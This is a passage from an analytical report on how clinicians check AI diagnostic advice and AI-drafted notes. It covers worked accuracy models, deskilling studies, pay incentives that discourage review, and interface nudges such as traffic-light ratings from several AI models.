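| Shaw and Nave's puzzles | 71.0% | 45.8% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Lyell and colleagues' dangerous drugs | 91.7% | 50.9% | 22.2% | 41% |

In both, the loss of good advice accounted for more than half of the gap. If the same split applied in Pakistan, bad advice would account for four or five of the 11.6 points, but the tasks are so different that there is no strong reason to expect this. Goh and colleagues' result suggests the opposite, because if good advice adds only two points, bad advice must account for most of the gap. However, they tested other physicians on other cases, so their result doesn't settle the matter either.

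Bad advice can itself do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below their unaided level. The paper also reports that correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, since the probability could rise tenfold only if people were nearly always wrong without help.

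In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in one group were wrong, an error rate no hospital would tolerate. If a tool were wrong in 5% of cases, and physicians scored 62% on those and 85% on the rest, their average would be about 84%, only a point or so below the score with perfect advice. The trial is good evidence that trained physicians follow wrong recommendations even when they have time to check, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

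### When relying raises total accuracy

Suppose a physician sees 1,000 patients and would diagnose 75% of them correctly alone. A tool would diagnose 90% correctly. The physician accepts the tool's answer unless something looks wrong. They correct 40% of its errors, but they also replace 5% of its right answers with wrong ones.

Of 1,000 patients, the tool diagnoses 900 correctly, and the physician accepts 855 of those diagnoses. The physician also corrects 40 of the tool's 100 errors, so 895 patients get the right diagnosis, compared with 750 without the tool.

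But some of the remaining mistakes are new. If the tool's errors fall on easy and hard cases alike, the physician alone would have been right about 75 of the 100 patients it gets wrong. With the tool, they are right about only 40, so 35 patients get a wrong diagnosis because the physician relied on software. Relying also corrects 180 mistakes that the physician would otherwise have made. (This assumes that the 45 patients for whom they reject right advice are ones they would have got wrong anyway.)

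| | Right diagnoses | Old errors corrected | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 750 | – | – |
| With tool, catching 40% of its errors | 895 | 180 | 35 |
| With tool, catching 10% of its errors | 865 | 180 | 65 |
| Accepting everything | 900 | 225 | 75 |

The general formula for accuracy with the tool is

A = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)c

where t is the tool's accuracy, r is the share of right answers the physician rejects, and c is the share of wrong answers they catch and correct. Relying raises accuracy when A is higher than what the physician would achieve alone. With the catch and rejection rates above, that happens if the tool is right more than about 64% of the time.

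The third row shows roughly how overload might affect checking. The physician gets 30 fewer diagnoses right but still does far better than alone. If the busy shift has also cut unaided accuracy to 65%, the tool adds 215 right diagnoses, compared with 145 on a quiet night.

Average accuracy doesn't show how harmful the errors are. In the second row, relying on the tool corrects about five errors for each new one, so it stops being worthwhile if the new errors are more than five times as harmful as the old ones. If the physician catches only 10% of the tool's errors, the limit falls to less than three. A tool that improves many minor diagnoses but occasionally leads a physician to drop a correct diagnosis of ruptured aorta could easily do more harm than good, even with excellent accuracy. Measuring harm directly would be better, but few experiments do so.

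The last row shows that a human check doesn't always help. Accepting all the tool's advice gives 900 right diagnoses, while careful review gives 895, because the physician corrects 40 of the tool's errors but rejects 45 of its right answers. Review improves accuracy only if (1 − t)c is larger than tr. If the tool is right 90% of the time, the physician must catch errors at more than 9 times the rate at which they reject right answers, and if it is right 99% of the time, at more than 99 times that rate.

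An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argued that this already happens. According to Medical Economics, the essay concludes from data in medicine and other fields that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together. Goh and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GPT-4 scored 92% by itself and 76% with a physician in charge. But their study used written cases, in which somebody had already collected and ordered the facts. With a real patient, the physician may know something the software doesn't, such as that the patient with "no chest pain" had chest pain an hour ago. The example also assumes that a physician who doubts the tool overrules it immediately. Going back to the patient or ordering a test first should lose far fewer right answers.

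### Newer models and rarer errors

The models in these trials are old. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o before that. Models have improved quickly between generations. In Brodeur and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% of 70 difficult published cases, while the preview version of o1 did so in 88.6%. On five cases about treatment, the median score rose from 42% to 86%. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, so these studies are more likely to underestimate the benefits than overestimate them.

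Fewer mistakes should help patients overall. In the example, a tool that is right 99% of the time leaves 10 errors per 1,000 patients even if nobody checks it, while one that is right 90% of the time leaves 60 even if a physician catches 40% of its errors. But each remaining mistake may be harder to catch.

Physicians who rely on the tool get out of practice. If a physician reviews 30 outputs per shift and the tool is wrong once in 20, they see an error on most shifts. If it is wrong once in 500, they see one about every 17 shifts and, at two minutes per check, spend nearly 17 hours checking to find it. It's hard to stay alert for such rare errors, as the simulator volunteers with the most reliable automation found.

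A less obvious reason is that a clinician's doubt becomes a less reliable sign of error as the tool improves. Suppose a physician doubts 40% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. With a tool that is right 90% of the time, they will doubt 85 outputs in 1,000, and 40 of those will be wrong. With a tool that is right 99% of the time, they will doubt about 54, and only four will be wrong. After a dozen false suspicions for each real error, a sensible physician starts to assume that the tool is right even when they doubt it. That assumption is usually correct, but it also leads them to accept the four wrong outputs.

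The errors that remain may also be more convincing. Developers and users presumably notice absurd answers first, so the remaining errors are more likely to be plausible diagnoses that are wrong for the patient. This is speculative, and trials like Qazi and colleagues' can't test it. Their trial had errors in three of six cases, so a participant who noticed one would have had good reason to look for more. A realistic experiment would need hundreds of outputs per physician and very few errors, which makes it expensive.

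### Loss of skill

In the example so far, the physician's own ability stays fixed. But if people practise less because a tool does the work, they may get worse at the task and at recognising when the tool is wrong.

The evidence most people cite is a 2025 study from Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou (2025) reviews in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The researchers compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

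The software may not have caused the fall, though a fall of that size in three months among such experienced people would be alarming if it did. The study was observational, and Zhou points out that the patients differed before and after and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. One of the differences strengthens the finding, because the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. This is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived, which suggests that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

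A larger Norwegian study didn't find the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period when they used similar software. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
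|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its level before the software was introduced, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a modest loss of skill, but its lower end is slightly above the Polish figure of 0.69. The studies used different measures, and the Norwegian one wasn't randomised either. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the results for that group are uncertain.

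*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) reports no decline in unassisted detection over three years at one centre in Japan. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas seemed to improve even without the software. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of such systems.

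Together, these studies make a large, general loss of skill from polyp-detection software look unlikely. Budzyń and colleagues have described their own work as hypothesis-generating. They also raise the possibility that doctors in the comparison group of any such trial have become less skilled through using the tool on other days, in which case the trial would exaggerate how much the tool helps. In the worked example, a physician's unaided accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, which makes the software look ten points more valuable even though no patient is better off.

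It isn't clear how far this applies to emergency diagnosis, where the physician has to gather and weigh facts rather than spot a shape on a screen. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, a group that includes intensive care specialists, argue that clinicians naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and use the attention elsewhere. They think this is harmless as long as people keep the abilities they need when the tool is absent or misleading. For a physician who uses a language model to list diagnoses, those include most of the abilities needed to diagnose alone. If the tool is right 99% of the time, a department that sees 200 patients a day will need them for about two of those patients.

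## How productivity pressure can reward skipping review

A physician who can spot a tool's mistakes may still have little incentive to look for them. Hospitals routinely record how many patients a physician sees and how long those patients wait, but they are much less likely to know whether the physician read a drafted note before signing it.

### What a check costs and returns

Suppose a clinician considers only their own interests. They gain by reviewing an output when

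p × d × H > t × v

where p is the chance that the output contains a serious error, d is the chance that review catches it, H is what an uncaught error would cost the clinician, t is the number of minutes the review takes, and v is what a minute is worth to the clinician. H includes guilt and a damaged reputation as well as complaints and lawsuits. Similarly, v includes getting home on time as well as pay.

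In a hypothetical example, a physician receives 40 outputs in a shift and spends two minutes checking each one. Review takes 80 minutes, enough time to see about 2.7 patients at two patients an hour. If 2% of the outputs are seriously wrong and review catches 60% of those, the physician catches one error per 167 minutes of review, or about one every two shifts. With a better tool that is seriously wrong 0.5% of the time, the physician catches one per 667 minutes, or about one every eight shifts.

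To compare the two sides in money, suppose the physician earns $60 per patient, so that a minute is worth $2 and a check costs $4. A minute might be worth twice as much on a busy night, when the physician badly wants to clear the queue.

| Outputs seriously wrong | Patients the physician could see in the time it takes to catch one error | Review pays if an error costs the clinician more than (minute worth $2) | Same, with a minute worth $4 |
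|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.6 | $333 | $667 |
| 0.5% | 22 | $1,333 | $2,667 |

The better tool makes each minute of review look less worthwhile, even though the physician is just as careful and the errors are just as harmful. Patients are still better off with the better tool, which leaves 0.2 serious errors per shift without any review, while the weaker tool leaves 0.32 after review.

The amounts in the table are small compared with what most physicians would pay to avoid harming someone. But physicians may not hear about a serious error they signed off on, because a colleague corrects it, the patient recovers anyway, or the harm shows up at another hospital. If they heard about every one, self-interest alone would keep nearly everyone checking. If they hear about only one uncaught error in 20, each one they hear about must cost them about $6,700 with the weaker tool, or $26,700 with the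 better one, for review to be worth their time at $2 a minute.

The patient bears most of the harm from an uncaught error. Suppose a serious one does an average of $5,000 in damage to the patient and costs the physician $250. With the weaker tool, a check is worth $60 to the patient and $3 to the physician, who gives up $4 to do it. A physician who followed the incentive would skip the check, even though the patient would willingly pay more than $4 for it.

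Other patients bear part of the delay, however. If ten people are waiting for the same physician, a two-minute check adds 20 minutes to their combined wait. At 50 cents a minute, that costs them $10, far less than the $60 benefit. But with the better tool, a check is worth only $15 to the patient, and if 20 people are waiting, it costs them $20. Skipping the average check can therefore be right even from the patients' point of view when the queue is long and the tool is good, but the physician has an incentive to skip it long before that point.

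#### How realistic the numbers are

Software that drafts notes may make errors in more than 2% of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an evaluation of 12,999 sentences, of which 1.47% were hallucinations, with no basis in the original data. Of those hallucinations, 44% could have affected the patient's diagnosis or management. If errors this serious were spread independently, a 20-sentence note would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one.

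Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial products had drafted from the same 142 consultations, none of them in emergency care. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. Two AI models did most of the verifying and were instructed to reject any supposed error they could defensibly refute.

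A check may also take longer than two minutes and catch more than 60% of errors. *For the record*, a review of note-drafting technology, cites a simulation in which clinicians averaged 4.5 minutes editing each draft. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, an 88% reduction. With those two figures and a 2% error rate, a physician would catch one serious error per 256 minutes of checking.

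Clinicians don't know their tool's true error rate, so they have to estimate it from the errors they notice. Those who check less will notice fewer errors and conclude that the tool is more accurate than it is, which makes the next check seem even less worthwhile.

### Pay, pace and waiting-time targets

Many American physicians earn part of their income through relative value units (RVUs), a points system that Medicare, the public insurer for older people, uses to price medical services. Under such a contract, physicians can earn more by using saved time to see another patient, but they earn no points for careful reading. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* (Atiku and Olakotan, 2026) analyses 484 comments from clinicians' forums on Reddit. One commenter complained that proofreading "is disincentivized" wherever employers reward productivity above everything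 else.

RVUs may also discourage physicians from deleting text, because trimming an inflated AI draft takes time and may reduce the bill. American insurers often expect detailed documentation before they will pay for a complicated visit, and AI drafts tend to be detailed. A commenter who saw 30 patients a day with an AI scribe (software that listens to the consultation and drafts the note) called the notes "almost a little too good". Atiku and Olakotan worry that such notes could lead to inadvertent upcoding (billing for more than the visit justified), though they don't show that this has happened.

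A salaried physician can face similar pressure if the department compares colleagues by patients per hour. Everyone can see who is slow, but a slow physician may be checking more carefully, treating sicker patients or working inefficiently.

Length-of-stay targets affect some checks more than others. Examining a patient before accepting a sepsis alert may delay their departure, while checking a note after they have gone home doesn't. A physician trying to meet the target would therefore have more reason to rush the sepsis check, even though an error there can do immediate harm.

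England's emergency departments have a target of admitting, transferring or discharging patients within four hours of arrival. A two-minute check doesn't affect whether the department meets the target if it happens one hour into a visit, but it can cause a miss at three hours and 58 minutes. After four hours, the target has already been missed, so the check no longer affects it. NHS emergency doctors don't normally earn more by meeting the target, so the pressure on them comes from managers and colleagues.

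Crowding doesn't always make a physician's time more valuable for treating patients. If boarded patients occupy every room, a physician who finishes early may have nowhere to examine the next person, so skipping a check would do little to shorten the queue. It might still help the physician leave on time.

### Where the saved minutes go

The model assumes that physicians can turn saved time into something they value. Studies of AI scribes can test this assumption, because the scribes are supposed to save time and researchers have counted how many patients physicians see when using them.

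AI scribes don't seem to have raised throughput in American emergency departments. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* summarises a study of more than 198,000 encounters at four sites. AI scribes cut median documentation time by about 1.6 minutes per note and human scribes cut it by 3.3, but neither increased physicians' hourly productivity. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving of 73 seconds per encounter. At the AI scribe rates, a physician who sees 16 patients in a shift would save about 20 to 25 minutes, but that time is scattered across the shift and hard to use for another consultation.

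A London trial reported a much larger effect. According to Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits for patients and clinicians* (2025), the emergency department at St George's Hospital saw 13.4% more patients per shift with an AI scribe, and clinicians completed the initial note in half the time. However, St George's own *Emergency department clinicians able to see more patients* describes the same 13.4% as an increase in "patient capacity", which could mean that clinicians had time to see more patients, not that they did. The trial's full report, Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the department as an individual case example, so the result comes from one site.

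The gain is also hard to reconcile with the American time savings. For a clinician who normally sees seven or eight patients per shift, a 13.4% increase means one extra patient. Saving 1.6 minutes a note would free about 12 minutes per shift, which isn't enough to see another emergency patient. Perhaps notes at St George's took much longer to begin with, or something else changed.

In outpatient clinics, AI scribes have been associated with small increases in visits and billing. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, compared 698 physicians who adopted AI scribes at the University of California, San Francisco, with 867 who didn't. Relative to the others, adopters had 0.80 more visits and billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) per week, worth $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. The university hadn't required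 them to see more patients. Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra RVUs reflected more care, more accurate billing or upcoding.

A larger study at several institutions compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who didn't. The scribe users spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled patient time and had 0.49 more visits a week, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. A clinician with 32 scheduled hours a week would save about 54 minutes. If a visit takes half an hour, the extra visits would use only about a quarter of that time. The additional revenue was $167 per clinician per month, and work in the record outside normal hours didn't change significantly, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*.

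Reports from individual health systems vary. Providence, an American hospital group, found that RVUs increased but daily patient volume did not change, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians*. In Becker's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, an executive at Memorial Healthcare System in Florida reported 6% more appointments a day. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* reviews an earlier comparison across 12 specialties that found no significant change in projected RVUs.

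So some of the saved time goes to extra work, but usually not much. These studies also don't show how clinicians saved the time. A physician could finish a note 1.6 minutes sooner by typing less or by checking less.

#### Expectations of a faster pace

Employers could still come to expect clinicians to see more patients, even if few extra patients have been seen so far. BJGP Life's *The double-edged sword*, a commentary on British general practice, mentions "murmurs" of using the saved time to see two extra patients a day. It urges caution because consultations are already short and many doctors work unpaid overtime. The commentary is one writer's account of what people are discussing, and offers little evidence of what emergency departments require.

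The financial case for the London scribe depends on clinicians seeing more patients. Economists at the York Health Economics Consortium valued one additional patient per shift per clinician at £270.93 a day. They estimated that using the scribe across England's emergency departments would add 9,259 consultations a day and £658 million of capacity a year. A hospital that buys a scribe to see more patients has reason to be disappointed if physicians spend the saved time checking drafts, although that may be the best use of the time.

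### Paying for accuracy or for checking

A hospital could try to counter the pressure by paying clinicians for accurate work. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that this becomes increasingly expensive as the tool improves. In their model, an AI gives a wrong answer with probability p, and a person chooses how much effort e to spend checking it. They catch an error with probability q(e), so the answer they submit is correct with probability

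1 − p(1 − q(e))

If the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, perfect checking raises accuracy only from 99.5% to 100%. Someone who earns a fixed amount for each correct answer can therefore earn 99.5% of the maximum without checking any of them. The employer pays almost entirely for answers the software got right by itself.

Yin and colleagues show that, with payments of this kind, the employer must pay an average of at least C/p per task to sustain a given level of effort, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on the level of effort. If the error rate falls to a quarter of its original value, this minimum quadruples. Under more elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy, such as random spot checks or bonuses for a high overall score, the required payment may rise more slowly, but it still grows without limit as p approaches zero.

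The proof assumes that payments can't be negative. Fining physicians for each error would cost the employer nothing, but the fine would also have to grow as errors became rarer. Legal liability is a little like such a fine, which is one reason the theorem doesn't imply that physicians will stop checking.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School had already described a version of this problem, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation might rationally delay a better tool, accept its occasional failures without human checks, or even prefer a less reliable tool that keeps people engaged. Choosing the less reliable tool would leave patients worse off in the example above.

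Yin and colleagues propose giving the AI deliberately wrong answers in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus when the person corrects them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however accurate the AI is. In their simplest example, effort equals the share of tasks with planted errors multiplied by the bonus. With errors planted in 5% of tasks and a bonus worth 12 units, people would catch 60% of errors, whether the AI's own error rate was 2% or 0.5%. Getting the same effort by paying for correct answers would take 30 units per correct answer at the 2% error rate and 120 at the 0.5% rate.

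Planting errors to test reviewers was designed for work like labelling data, where a missed planted error does little damage. A false sepsis alert planted on a real patient could lead to unnecessary treatment, so a hospital would have to intercept any that clinicians accepted. The hospital could instead put old errors into practice cases, but clinicians would know they were being tested.

An employer could also reward checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI (2026)* presents a theoretical model of workers who can hand tasks to AI. In the model, a bonus proportional to the amount of checking makes unchecked delegation less attractive, and it works best on people who are moderately good at checking but have little reason to do it. To pay such a bonus, a hospital would have to observe how much each clinician checks, but the electronic record mostly shows how long a note was open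 and what changed in it.

### Editing time in 14 emergency departments

Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, measured editing time when Inova, a health system in Virginia, introduced an AI scribe in its 14 emergency departments. Between May 2024 and June 2025, clinicians used the scribe for 8.6% of 315,242 notes (8.4% by the paper's count of 26,583 AI notes). About half of the 329 clinicians tried it, and all of those also wrote notes without it, so the researchers could compare the same clinician's editing time on both kinds of note.

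Editing took about as long with the AI scribe as without it. Among 164 clinicians who edited notes both ways, AI notes took a median of 0.17 minutes longer (95% CI −1.00 to 1.55). Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note, and 9.4% of AI notes contained text copied from earlier records, compared with 18.3% of the others. They also finished AI notes hours earlier, which Kashiouris and colleagues attribute to starting sooner rather than editing faster.

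The typical clinician spent about 19 minutes actively editing an AI note, which suggests that they did more than sign it. But the new template changed only the history, examination and assessment sections to suit the scribe, so much of that time may have gone on other parts of the note that clinicians still completed themselves. The unchanged editing time therefore does not prove that clinicians still review carefully.

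Inova's measure of editing time is also a poor guide to review. The clock started at the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft appeared, so it missed any reading before that. It also left out idle periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. If a physician read the draft for two minutes without touching the keyboard or mouse, or went back to ask the patient about the chest pain, that time would not count, even though these are some of the best ways to review a note.

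The researchers also excluded notes that contained text but had an editing time of zero, which they considered implausible. That is reasonable if zeros are usually recording errors. But a physician who signed an AI draft without changing it might also produce a zero, so the analysis could have left out the notes that received no review. The published results don't show how many there were.

Even accurate times would measure different work for the two kinds of note. With a conventional note, clinicians were revising their own words, and the time spent on the initial typing or dictation wasn't counted, whereas with an AI note they were reading an account of the conversation that they hadn't written. Checking the AI note properly might take longer, in which case equal times would suggest too little review. Clinicians might also spend the time rewriting clumsy sentences without comparing any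 of the facts with what the patient said.

In Handel and colleagues' study, editing time fell under heavy load, so a sudden drop in the same department might be a warning. But editing time can't show whether clinicians caught the errors, and Kashiouris and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the notes.

Clinicians' average self-reported mental workload fell from 72 to 32 out of 100 after the scribe was introduced, but only 25 people answered the survey before the change and 15 afterwards, all of them users of the scribe. If the fall is real, they may be doing less clerical work, less checking or both. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that the scribe may replace some of the work of writing with looking for subtle errors.

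### Drafts that clinicians leave unchanged

Some researchers count changes to the text instead of measuring time. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI-drafted clinic notes unedited. They changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The software's accuracy is unlikely to have varied that much between physicians, so much of this range must reflect their specialty, their taste or how carefully they read. The vendor reported this measure for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes, and the rest may have been different.

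*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* examined 248 notes by 20 emergency doctors. The doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, so in at least half of the notes they kept every word the software had written. They seem to have treated the drafts as incomplete more often than as wrong. That could be a fair judgement, or they may have noticed missing information more easily than false information. The researchers estimated that reading all the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. This is less than half the two minutes in the model, but it covers only reading, not looking anything up.

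The number of edits is a poor measure of a note's safety, because a correct draft may need none and a heavily edited one may still contain the original mistake. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI (2025)*, physicians reviewed notes and patient messages that an AI had drafted after simulated consultations, and often edited them, in many cases to shorten them. Independent evaluators compared the edited notes with the originals and found no significant improvement in the quality of care, including the diagnoses and treatment plans. If a hospital rewarded edits, clinicians would probably make more of them, but this might not make the notes safer.

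#### Messages to patients

AI-drafted replies to patients' messages show more clearly what clinicians reject, because clinicians can write their own reply instead. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages (2025)* used software to look for errors in 1,570 drafts, of which clinicians had used 132 and discarded the rest. The software found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, so clinicians apparently filtered out many bad drafts.

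Some subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used, including failures to tell a patient to seek more urgent care. We would expect this if people noticed wrong statements more easily than missing ones. But the difference for urgent care was 1.1 percentage points, or only one or two of the 132 messages. Clinicians may also have used drafts mainly for simple questions, where the software makes fewer errors.

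*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that most clinicians in early trials didn't use drafted replies much, that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending, and that time savings were inconsistent. These findings don't suggest that clinicians widely accepted drafts without review, although answering messages at a desk is less pressured than working in an emergency department.

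### Why many clinicians still check

In the model, review is a burden that clinicians would rather avoid, but many regard it as part of their job. Some commenters in Atiku and Olakotan's study insisted on proofreading every note, and one warned that a hallucination becomes the clinician's responsibility as soon as they sign. Such a person has a high H in the model. Professional pride or fear of harming a patient can keep H high even when nobody would trace the error back to them.

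Clinicians who feel responsible for an AI-drafted report can spend all the time it saves on checking it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence (2026)*, three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, but reported no overall time savings because they still checked everything. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". The finding is encouraging for patient safety, but it comes from only three physicians, who did not have a full waiting room to get through.

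*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* gives some evidence that clinicians review more when mistakes could have worse consequences for them. Those who faced closer scrutiny of their billing and legal risk reported putting more effort into correcting AI notes. But their notes also required more complicated reasoning, and the drafts may have contained more to correct.

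Overload can also make physicians more cautious. The busy physicians in Handel and colleagues' study admitted more patients, and a busy physician who doubts an AI's advice might similarly order another test instead of accepting it. This caution protects the patient and possibly the physician, but it doesn't require anyone to read the AI's output more carefully.

Fear of blame is also an uneven incentive to review. A missed heart attack may lead to a lawsuit, while a false detail in a note may mislead another doctor months later without anyone finding out where it came from. Clinicians who respond to blame will check diagnostic suggestions more carefully than notes, even if errors in notes do more harm in total.

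### Whether pay changes review

None of the studies above varied clinicians' pay or targets and then measured how well they reviewed AI output. The claim that productivity pressure leads clinicians to skip review therefore rests on theory, their own accounts, and evidence that they do less of some other tasks when they are busy. The claim is plausible, but these studies do not show whether the effect is large.

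In the closest experiment, by Shaw and Nave, payment and feedback together led people to reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers. This suggests that incentives can improve checking, but no group earned more by finishing more puzzles, so the experiment did not test whether paying by volume makes checking worse.

Hospitals could learn more when they change physicians' contracts for other reasons. If a group of emergency physicians moved from hourly pay to RVUs, researchers could compare drafted notes with recordings of the consultations and count the errors that remained in the signed versions. They would need to follow the same physicians before and after the change, alongside a similar group whose pay stayed the same. If volume pay discourages review, more errors should remain after the switch, especially when patients are waiting and rooms are available. If the number didn't change, professional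 norms and fear of harm would probably be stronger than assumed in the model.

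## Tool designs meant to prevent unreviewed acceptance

Hospitals find it hard to reward clinicians for checking a tool's output, because they can rarely see who has checked. They can instead change the tool so that clinicians are less likely to accept a wrong output without thinking. A good design makes overloaded clinicians accept wrong advice less often without making them reject correct advice, and it takes little of their time.

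A warning that leads physicians to reject more wrong outputs can also lead them to reject more right ones, and it takes time to read. Suppose a tool is wrong in 50 of every 1,000 outputs, and a new warning makes physicians reject an additional 30% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the right ones. They will reject 15 more wrong outputs, but also 19 more right ones. If each warning takes 30 seconds and a physician gets 40 outputs in a shift, the warnings will also take up 20 minutes of that shift. The 15 errors may be serious enough to justify this, but a trial that counted only rejected errors would miss both the rejected right outputs and the added time.

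### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who had already found that AI-trained physicians follow planted errors, tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 physicians, again with AI training, to two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each; three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and, for each case, a traffic light and a number summarising how three AI models had rated the recommendation.

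The group with the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from a small change to the screen, though the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The same physicians got both the lights and the benchmark figure, so the trial can't show which of the two helped.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial registration gives the planned rules for the lights. The raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, one of which had also given the advice. The light would be red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between. Averaging can mask one model's low rating. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 85%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average 87% and produce an orange light.

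#### Right advice and wrong advice

The researchers planned to award up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and fewer for other plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps, according to a clinical trial database (Syfrah, 2026). The score therefore doesn't count how many wrong recommendations physicians accepted. The abstract reports one average for all six cases, so the same gain could have come about in very different ways. The table shows three of them, and what each would mean for a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases instead of half.

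| Hypothetical effect of the lights | Change with wrong advice | Change with right advice | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They help only when the advice is wrong | +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| They also put physicians off right advice | +20.2 | −5 | +7.6 | −3.7 |
| They also encourage physicians to use right advice | +10.2 | +5 | +7.6 | +5.3 |

A hospital would want the lights in the third case but probably not in the second. The third case is quite possible, since physicians often ignore good advice and a reassuring light might persuade them to take it.

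#### Judgement or more offloading

A physician who sees a red light may go back to the case and work out what is wrong, using the light only to notice that the output needs checking. Another may discard every recommendation with a red light and accept the others, which leaves the whole review to another piece of software. Both physicians would do well in this trial as long as the lights were usually right.

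Researchers could tell physicians who still review the advice from those who follow the lights by including cases where the light is wrong, such as a green light beside a planted error. Physicians who review the advice would catch some of these errors, while those who follow the lights would probably catch fewer than they would with no light.

Handing over part of the review can still be sensible when time is short. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the light is red for 40 of those and for 95 of the right ones. Checking the 135 red outputs at two minutes each takes four and a half hours, compared with 33 hours for all 1,000, and could uncover 40 errors. Checking 135 outputs at random would uncover about seven. However, the other ten errors have no red light, and a busy physician is unlikely to look for them.

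Adding models helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models fails to flag a wrong recommendation 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss it in about 10%. Some shared blind spots are likely, because developers train their models on much of the same text. The models also receive the same case notes, so if the notes wrongly include "no chest pain", all three will start from that false fact, and adding a fourth model won't help.

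The trial was probably an easy test in this respect, because GPT-5.1 rated errors that the researchers had inserted into the recommendations and that it might never have made itself. It may be much less likely to rate its own errors as doubtful. A stronger test would use errors that the advising model made on its own.

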